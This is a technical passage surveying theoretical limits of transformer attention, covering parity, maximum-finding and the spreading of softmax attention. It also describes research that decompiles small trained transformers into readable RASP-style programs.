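Parity is simple to state and comes up in ordinary logic, where the truth of a statement with nested negations depends on whether their number is odd or even. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no transformer with single-token hard attention can compute parity for all lengths. The proof fixes a small share of the symbols so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Changing any one of the others should reverse the answer, but it leaves the output unchanged.

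The argument doesn't apply to every question about a whole string. To check that a string contains only 1s, a head can attend to a 0 if there is one. A single 0 is enough for the model to answer no, whereas no small set of symbols is ever enough to determine parity.

For softmax, Hahn proved a weaker limit. If the layers between attention steps respond smoothly to their inputs, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the output by an amount proportional to 1/n. A transformer could still give the right answer every time, but on long strings it could give that answer only slightly more probability than the wrong one.

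Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built such a transformer by hand. It has two layers and adds a special token at position 0, where it gives its answer. Take the string 101, which makes four tokens in all:

1. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all four tokens and averages a value that is 1 for each 1 in the string. The result is 2/4.
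2. A feed-forward layer compares this share with each token's position divided by 4. They match at position 2, so it marks that position.
3. In the second layer, one head puts more weight on odd positions and another puts more on even positions. Both look for the mark, and the model subtracts the second result from the first.

Position 2 is even, so the difference is negative and the model outputs "even". With a moderate setting for the second layer's heads, the difference is about −0.095, and the model gives "odd" a probability of 0.476. For a string of 99 symbols, the difference is about 0.00015 above or below zero, and the probability of "odd" is 0.50004 or 0.49996.

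Chiang and Cholak ran this model on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it was always right. They also showed that layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can make the model assign high probability to its answer at any string length. This requires leaving out the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

The transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on parity failed to learn it. In Li and Cotterell's experiments, the best transformer reached 52.1% accuracy, barely above guessing, while the LSTM scored 100% in every run. The hand-built solution depends on two unusual things: a positional encoding that contains each position divided by the length, and exact comparison of very small numbers. Parity also has no C-RASP program. Hard attention cannot compute parity, and trained softmax models don't learn to, even though softmax attention can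 express it. Yang and colleagues mention this failure in training as a reason to take hard attention seriously as a model of real transformers.

These limits apply to a model that must answer immediately. If it can write intermediate steps, it can record whether the count so far is odd or even and read that back. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, note that transformers with such steps can, in principle, compute anything a computer can.

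### Maximum: attention that spreads out

With hard attention, a single head can find the maximum if its scores rise with the size of the item. The past-only logic can also express the maximum if there are finitely many possible items. For digits, "the maximum is 7" means that the input contains a 7 but no 8 or 9.

A softmax head can do the same on short lists, but its attention spreads out as the list grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this is unavoidable for transformers with a finite vocabulary. Suppose that a head's highest and lowest scores differ by δ. Its largest weight among N tokens is then

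a ≤ exp(δ/θ) / N

because each exponential in the softmax total is at least exp(−δ/θ) times the largest one. The spread δ cannot keep growing with the text. Each attention layer only averages values from a bounded region, and feed-forward layers map a bounded region to another bounded region, so queries and keys stay bounded however many tokens there are. With enough tokens, every weight therefore falls below any chosen level.

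If one token scores 5 higher than each of the other N − 1 tokens, its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + N − 1). To get half the weight, it must score ln(N − 1) higher than each of them.

| Tokens | Top weight with a lead of 5 | Same lead, temperature 0.5 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 99.96% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 18% | 11.5 |

Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the maximum of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp on lists of that size but spread towards equal weights as they kept doubling the number of items. They saw a similar effect in Gemma 2B when they asked it for the maximum of increasingly long sequences.

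They also measured the spread of scores in Gemma 2B on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across heads was 5.7, and the largest value was 14.8. With a spread of 5.7, no token in a text of that length can get more than about 7% of the weight, so a typical head cannot pick out one token among thousands. A spread of 14.8 allows more than 99%, so some heads still can.

This seems to contradict Li and Cotterell, whose transformers can find the largest digit in a string of any length. The results differ again because of precision: the spreading theorem assumes exact arithmetic, in which a huge number of tiny weights adds up. In float16, exp(−18) rounds to zero, so tokens whose scores are 18 below the top would add nothing, however many there were. The spreads in Gemma 2B are too small for this to happen.

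Lowering the temperature sharpens attention. At θ = 0.5, a lead of 5 acts like a lead of 10, but the table shows that this only postpones the problem. A temperature of zero would avoid the problem by turning softmax into hard attention. However, large transformers tend to train poorly with hard attention, and switching a trained model to it can make its answers worse. Veličković and colleagues explain that a head can be sharp only if its weight matrices are large, which encourages overfitting. On larger inputs, the wrong item may then get the highest score, and at zero temperature it would take all the weight. They propose adapting the temperature to the input when the model is in use, but call this an ad hoc fix.

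Chiang and Cholak tried a related change, which was to multiply all scores by the logarithm of the text's length n. It helped transformers to check the first symbol of strings longer than those in training, and also helped with translating longer sentences. An original lead of c then gives the top token a weight of

nᶜ / (nᶜ + n − 1)

For a lead of 1, this is about one half at any length. For a lead of 2, it approaches one as the length grows. For a lead of 0.5, it is only about 1% at 10,000 tokens and keeps falling, so the head still has to learn a large enough lead. Sparse attention also helps, by limiting the number of competitors. If an indexer passes on only 2,048 tokens, a lead of 7.6 is always enough to give the right token half the weight, provided that it is among them.

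### "Attend to A if present, otherwise to B"

A hard-attention head can follow this rule if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than everything else. In the language Yang and colleagues used in their proof, every attention operation includes an "otherwise", a default answer for when no token meets its condition. One of their programs behaves much like an induction head. It finds the most recent earlier occurrence of a letter and returns the number that followed it, or a question mark if the letter is new.

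Softmax can approximate the rule because each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose A scores 10, B scores 5 and every other token scores 0. In a ten-token text with one A and one B, A gets 99% of the weight. If a token that scores 0 replaces A, B gets 94%.

The approximation fails when there are many B's. One A among 1,000 B's gets only 13% of the weight, because a lead of 5 is too small, as the table above shows. To guarantee half the weight among 1,000 tokens, A would need to lead B by about 6.9, and B would need to lead the rest by as much. The total spread would be 13.8, close to the largest that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B. A third choice, C, would add another 6.9 to the spread.

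Some real heads follow a rule of this form when B is the attention sink. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B and induction heads both attend to the first token when the token they match is absent. The first token's value adds very little, so the head then has almost no effect.

It is less clear whether heads also rank two kinds of meaningful token, A and B, in this way. Luger and colleagues suggested that they might, but none of the heads they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku was an example, and nobody seems to have tested it since. A test would need texts with only A, texts with only B, and texts with one A and a growing number of B's. If A gets 90% of the weight against one B, under softmax it should get half against nine equally strong B's, whereas a head that truly gave priority to A would still give it nearly all the weight.

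## Small transformers translated into programs

Theorems about C-RASP and softmax establish what some transformer could compute, or what an idealised learner would find, but not whether an ordinary trained transformer that solves a task contains a program for it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* by rewriting small transformers as programs and deleting every part that made little difference to the answers. This often left a few readable lines, mainly in models that also worked on inputs longer than any in training.

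### RASP and its early uses

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP in 2021 as a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A select operation compares each query token with each key token and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as a QK circuit does. An aggregate operation averages some value over the marked tokens. Element-wise operations work on each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. This invented program finds doubled letters:

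1. s = select(key position = query position − 1)
2. before = aggregate(s, letter)
3. doubled = (before = letter)

In "hello", line 2 returns "l" at the second "l", so line 3 is true there and false everywhere else. A transformer could do the same with a previous-token head followed by a feed-forward layer.

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a RASP program into transformer weights, which gives researchers a network whose correct explanation they already know. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes an attempt to learn the reverse mapping, from weights to program, using random programs and their compiled weights. Success would be weak evidence that the method works on ordinary models, because there is no reason to expect training to arrange weights as neatly as a compiler does.

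*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) presents a modified transformer that is trained with the usual gradient methods but restricted to discrete choices, so that software can convert it into a readable program. The paper shows that training can find such programs when the architecture rules out most alternatives.

We can't tell from a model's answers alone which program it uses, because several programs may give the same answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. Sun and Toneva used RASP to build a transformer for each algorithm, then made 100 variants of each transformer. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

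The models' internal vectors did differ between algorithms. Sun and Toneva scored pairs of algorithms from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the vectors of one algorithm's variants are hard to tell apart from those of the other's. Pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

### Why a short program should help with longer inputs

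A rule such as "find the earlier copy of this token and write what came after it" is the same for ten tokens as for a thousand, so a model that has learned it should keep working when its inputs get longer. A model that has instead learned several patterns, each suited to the lengths in its training data, will probably fail on longer inputs.

Based on this idea, Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. The C-RASP results in the previous section support the conjecture, but they come from comparing tasks, not from examining individual models. If models generalise because they contain short programs, it should be possible to find such a program inside a model that generalises.

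### An exact translation

Huang and colleagues translated small GPT-2-style models, which add a learned position vector to each token's vector, into a version of RASP called D-RASP ("Decompiled RASP"). D-RASP's aggregate operation uses softmax weights, so it can reproduce any attention pattern exactly.

The translation begins with two facts about each position i, namely which token is there and which position it is. Let tᵢ be a list with a 1 for the token at position i and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and let pᵢ do the same for positions. If E holds the learned token vectors and P the learned position vectors, the starting vector is

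xᵢ = E tᵢ + P pᵢ

With W for a head's W_Qᵀ W_K, and leaving out the division by √d, the attention score is a sum of four terms:

sᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ (EᵀWE) tⱼ + tᵢᵀ (EᵀWP) pⱼ + pᵢᵀ (PᵀWE) tⱼ + pᵢᵀ (PᵀWP) pⱼ

Each bracket is a table whose entries a person can look up. For example, the entry of EᵀWE for "a" and "b" is the amount the head adds to the score when the query token is "a" and the key token is "b". Each of the four terms becomes one select line in the program.

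The head's average splits in the same way:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ = E (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ tⱼ) + P (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ pⱼ)

The first sum is a histogram of how much attention fell on each token in the vocabulary, and the second does the same for positions. Each sum becomes an aggregate line. A model with one layer and one head needs 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one element-wise step for the feed-forward layer, five lines that turn the variables into scores for the next token, and one line for the prediction.

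The program grows rapidly with each layer because every variable can feed every query, key and value. In a model with four heads per layer, each variable stays in the residual stream and also passes through four heads, which makes five versions of it. The feed-forward layer then adds a transformed copy of each version. The two initial variables become 20 after one layer, and 200, 2,000 and 20,000 after the next three. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads compares 2,000 variables on the query side with 2,000 on the key side. These comparisons take 16 million select lines, out of a total of 16,201,616.

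Layer normalisation gets in the way of an exact translation. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, a model subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, but the divisor changes with the input, so the score no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant:

(x − mean) / (standard deviation) × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

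where γ and β are the model's own parameters and γ′ is the new constant. The translation is exact only if this replacement leaves the model's behaviour essentially unchanged, which has to be checked for each model. The assumption is less strange than it may look. Baroni and colleagues had found in 2025 that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy it with little loss of performance.

### Cutting the program down

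To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, Huang and colleagues first remove whole connections between components, such as the one from a first-layer head to the keys of a second-layer head. They then remove paths through several components, and finally individual select terms.

Each connection has a gate. Closing it generally replaces what the connection carries with a learned constant, so the receiving component gets no information about the input through that connection. Training rewards closed gates and penalises changes in the model's predicted probabilities. This is ablation, as in the work on circuits, but the remaining operations apply at every position and every input length. In a copying task, the relevant earlier token could be anywhere, so an ordinary circuit would need a link to every position, while the program needs only one select line.

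The researchers next try to replace the learned tables and functions with entries from a small library. A table might become "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query", and a feed-forward function might become "keep only the largest entry". If no entry works, the researchers simplify the numbers and interpret them by eye. Library entries replaced 34% of the select tables and 19% of the feed-forward functions across the published programs, so people still do most of the interpretation by looking at heat maps.

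A decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the pruned program matches the model's answer at every position where the model had to answer. This threshold is stricter for longer outputs. If errors were independent, a 75-token output would require about 99.9% agreement per token, while a one-token answer requires only 90%. Two of the published programs fell below 90% after library entries replaced their learned parts. One of them, which takes three interleaved majority votes, dropped from 92% to 80%.

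### Which models contained a program

The models had at most four layers with four heads each. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as copying, sorting and counting. Others used formal languages, where the model had to list every symbol that could come next.

| | Tasks with models that generalised | Of these, decompiled | Tasks without | Of these, decompiled |
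|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

No model generalised on three of the algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. In the successful cases, the full translations reduced to much shorter programs. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer model to find the most frequent letter in a string. Their full translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines respectively, and both reduced to equivalent programs of three lines.

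For five of the formal languages, a model generalised but the method failed to decompile it, because fixing the divisor in layer normalisation changed the model's behaviour too much. One of the five was the language of balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing one number in the program for depth four gives a short program for depth three. The failure at depth three is therefore due to the particular trained model or the method, not the task.

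Another of the five is a language that C-RASP cannot express. The model did well on longer strings, but Huang and colleagues note that they had not designed especially hard tests for it.

When they trained ten models for each algorithmic task, using different random seeds, generalising and decompiling matched less closely. For copying without repeats, seven models generalised and seven decompiled. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbours repeats, all ten generalised but only seven decompiled. For the interleaved majority votes, two decompiled although none generalised. A short program and good performance on long inputs usually occur together, but a model can have either one without the other.

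Part of the link may also come from how Huang and colleagues tested the models. A program had to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which a model that doesn't generalise gives erratic answers that a simple program is unlikely to match. They therefore took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs, and required a match only on the short inputs. Three of the six could then be decompiled. The continued failure to decompile the other three is better evidence that a model can be accurate without containing a short program.

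### Copying, line by line

The copying task gives the model a list of different numbers between a start token and a separator, such as 1, 3, 4, 2. The model must repeat the list and then write an end token. The program extracted from a model with two layers of one head each is, in slightly simplified notation:

1. s1 = select(key position = query position − 1)
2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2 = select(key's a1 = query token; at the separator, key's a1 = start token)
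4. a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
5. scores = a2, ignoring start tokens and separators
6. bias = a small preference for the end token
7. prediction = softmax(scores + bias)

Lines 1 and 2 are a previous-token head, and lines 3 and 4 are an induction head that matches the current token against the stored ones.

| Token read | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
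| Stored in a1 | start | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Token written next | | | | | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | end |

For example, when the model has just written 3, the only position with a stored 3 is the original 4, so the model writes 4. After the final 2, the matching position is the separator. Line 5 ignores it, so the small bias in line 6 is enough to produce the end token.

The separator is a special case because no number precedes the list. There, the second head attends to the positions that store a start token. These are the 1 and the start token itself, which has nothing earlier to attend to and so stores its own identity. By the definitions of the operations, a2 is then half "start" and half "1", and line 5 discards the "start" half.

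The pipeline recovered this mechanism without anyone specifying it in advance. For a model trained to copy a list backwards, the program fetches the token before the match instead of the one after it.

A third copying task shows that a model can change its program during training while its accuracy stays about the same. In this task, numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers cannot, so the model has to match two tokens at once. At step 3,300, one model did this by adding scores from two select lines. One line gave points for matching the current token, the other gave points for matching the token before it, and only the correct position got both. Later in the same run, the model instead used a feed-forward layer to combine three neighbouring tokens into one code, and it matched those codes.

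The copying program's lines are tidy partly because of the researchers, who multiply every library table by 10,000. A match therefore scores 10,000 more than a non-match, and softmax gives it practically all the weight. The learned tables had the same general pattern and often contained large numbers, but they were less regular. This difference matters little for lengths up to 150, and the final program agreed with the model on 94% of inputs. On much longer lists, the program's attention would stay sharp while the model's would eventually spread out, as it must in any transformer with fixed weights and exact arithmetic.

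An extracted program can therefore perform better than the network it came from. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions to predict which actions are possible next. STRIPS is a classical planning format that lists the facts each action requires and the facts it makes true or false. Standard transformers failed on sequences much longer than those in training unless they used a special form of attention that favours the most recent match. A STRIPS model extracted from a transformer trained on short sequences worked on long ones. Because a program and its network can differ in this way, one still has to run the network to learn how it behaves on long inputs.

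### Histograms and soft choices

The copying program comes close to hard attention, but many of the others depend on averages. The program for the most frequent letter has no select line at all:

1. a1 = aggregate(all tokens equally, token)
2. scores = a1, ignoring start tokens and separators
3. prediction = softmax(scores)

The input "o b r o" has six tokens, counting the start token and separator. At the separator, a1 is 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 for each of the others, so the answer is "o". A plot of this head's attention would be uniform and would not show the answer, which comes from the histogram that the uniform weights produce.

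Sorting takes one soft choice and a step that makes it definite. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, the model must write 4, 9, 10, 15 and then the end token. Its program is:

1. s1 = select(query token, key token, with a learned table)
2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3. a1′ = element-wise function of a1
4. scores = a1′
5. prediction = softmax(scores)

The learned table gives the highest scores to keys slightly larger than the query, and lower scores as the gap grows. When the model has just written 4, the head attends mostly to 9, but also a little to 10 and 15, so the result in a1 is a mixture. The feed-forward function in line 3 then promotes the number with the largest share. In one sample, it singled out that number even though its share was only 0.56.

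When no larger number is left, the scores in line 1 are almost equal and the head spreads its attention widely. The same feed-forward function turns this even mixture into the end token. Describing the head as "attending to the next number" would leave out this signal for stopping. The final program matched the model on only 90% of inputs, down from 95% before simplification.

The program for balanced brackets solves a problem that came up with averages in the previous two sections. Write "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, nested at most four deep. One head attends equally to everything and records the shares of "a", "b" and the start token. A feed-forward function then applies three rules:

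- another "a" may follow if (share of a − share of b) < 4 × share of start
- "b" may follow if the share of a exceeds the share of b
- the string may end if the two shares are equal

An average gives only proportions, but there is exactly one start token, so dividing by its share turns proportions into counts. After "aab", the shares are 0.5 for "a", 0.25 for "b" and 0.25 for the start token. The difference between the "a" and "b" shares is 0.25, and dividing it by the start token's share gives 1, the number of open brackets. Unlike the fixed threshold in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, this model's threshold shrinks as the string grows, at the same rate as the average.

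The model still has to distinguish smaller differences as strings get longer. At 150 tokens, one open bracket changes the average by less than 0.01. The models for depths two and twelve gave "a" and "b" unequal weight, which makes the calculation more complicated. They remained accurate up to 150 tokens, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such unequal weights may cause errors on strings of unlimited length.

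### Attention that has to point

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe the Discrete Transformer, which follows on from Transformer Programs but works with numbers rather than categories. Its residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each component appends its result to the list instead of adding it to the existing values, so the results stay separate. An attention head can only fetch a number from one position. Small feed-forward units, usually with two inputs, do the arithmetic.

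Such hard choices have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues start with soft choices and lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training, which makes attention nearly hard. The models typically learned to give good answers slightly before they settled on definite choices.

After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head always looks back a fixed number of positions, or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each feed-forward unit, they use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces its outputs. One task was to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code simplified to

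y = x + x′ − 2xx′

where x is the current bit and x′ the one before it. The formula gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones, so it is exact.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They reached 67% on a task involving division by three and only 2% on one about magnetism. One of the perfect scores was on parity, which ordinary transformers fail to learn. This is probably because the model could use its own earlier answers, as it did in a task about a spring, so it needed only the last answer and the newest bit to compute parity.

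Zhang and colleagues could also steer which program the model found. To output the larger of two neighbouring numbers, it normally computed

x′ + max(0, x − x′)

with a feed-forward unit. When they removed all the feed-forward units, a head learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. The task was the same, but the attention pattern now contained the answer, whereas before it had shown only a look at the previous number.

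Each attention head in the Discrete Transformer points to one token and fetches one number from it. This makes the model easy to read, but a head that fetches one number cannot average over the whole text, which rules out the histogram in Huang and colleagues' programs. Counting has to proceed in small steps instead, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may need more layers as the input grows. Their extracted program for balanced brackets was 98% accurate. Ordinary small transformers use both pointing and averaging, and a method that assumes every head points would miss the program for finding the most frequent letter.

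### What carries over to language models

Huang and colleagues provide good evidence that ordinary training can produce short programs in small transformers. They doubt that a whole language model reduces to a short program, since predicting its training text requires grammar, world knowledge and much else. They suggest that language models may contain short subprograms, but leave the search for them to future work.

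Decompilation was easier because the experiments used small vocabularies and small models. The vocabularies had at most about 150 ordinary tokens, so a table of token pairs had at most about 22,500 entries and could be shown as a heat map. With 50,000 tokens, the table would have 2.5 billion entries. The number of possible paths also grows quickly with the number of layers and heads. By the same counting rule as above, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about 2 × 10¹⁷ variables before pruning. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but the result is readable only if very few remain.

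The translation also relies on a separate vector for each position in the residual stream, whereas many current language models encode position by rotating their queries and keys. Some programs depend heavily on absolute positions. For example, one model checked whether a string of a's had even length by comparing the current token's position with the start token's. Many of the other programs don't use positions, so this difference is more an obstacle to the current method than to the idea of translating transformers into programs.

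Training on a single task may be the most important difference between these small transformers and language models. Huang and colleagues saved copies of a list-copying model as it learned. At step 1,400, it was 99.9% accurate on lists of the training length and 81% accurate on the longest lists, but it couldn't be decompiled. The finished model could be decompiled, and its accuracy on those lists was 100% and 99%. A language model trains on any one such task only occasionally, among many others, and may never reach the stage at which it can be decompiled.

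Induction heads, which occur in real language models and work much like the copying program, are the best evidence on the other side. But the match they use is often looser than "the key equals the query", as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of "Aunt Sally". A subprogram for that behaviour would need tables of features instead of tokens, with graded entries, and it would miss whatever the features fail to capture.

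Sun and Toneva's method compares language models without writing out any program. They applied it to sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, using circuits that other researchers had already found. Pairs of one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model scored 0.13 on average, while pairs within the two families scored 0.73 and 0.92. If high scores indicate a shared algorithm, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion, though they would still have to find the algorithm in the smaller model.

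GPT-2 would be a natural model to search for a first subprogram. It uses the position scheme that the translation requires, it has induction heads, and the work on removing layer normalisation covered its largest version. A program extracted from it for repeating random tokens would have to pass the same test as the programs from the small models, by matching GPT-2's answers on lengths and tokens not used in the extraction.
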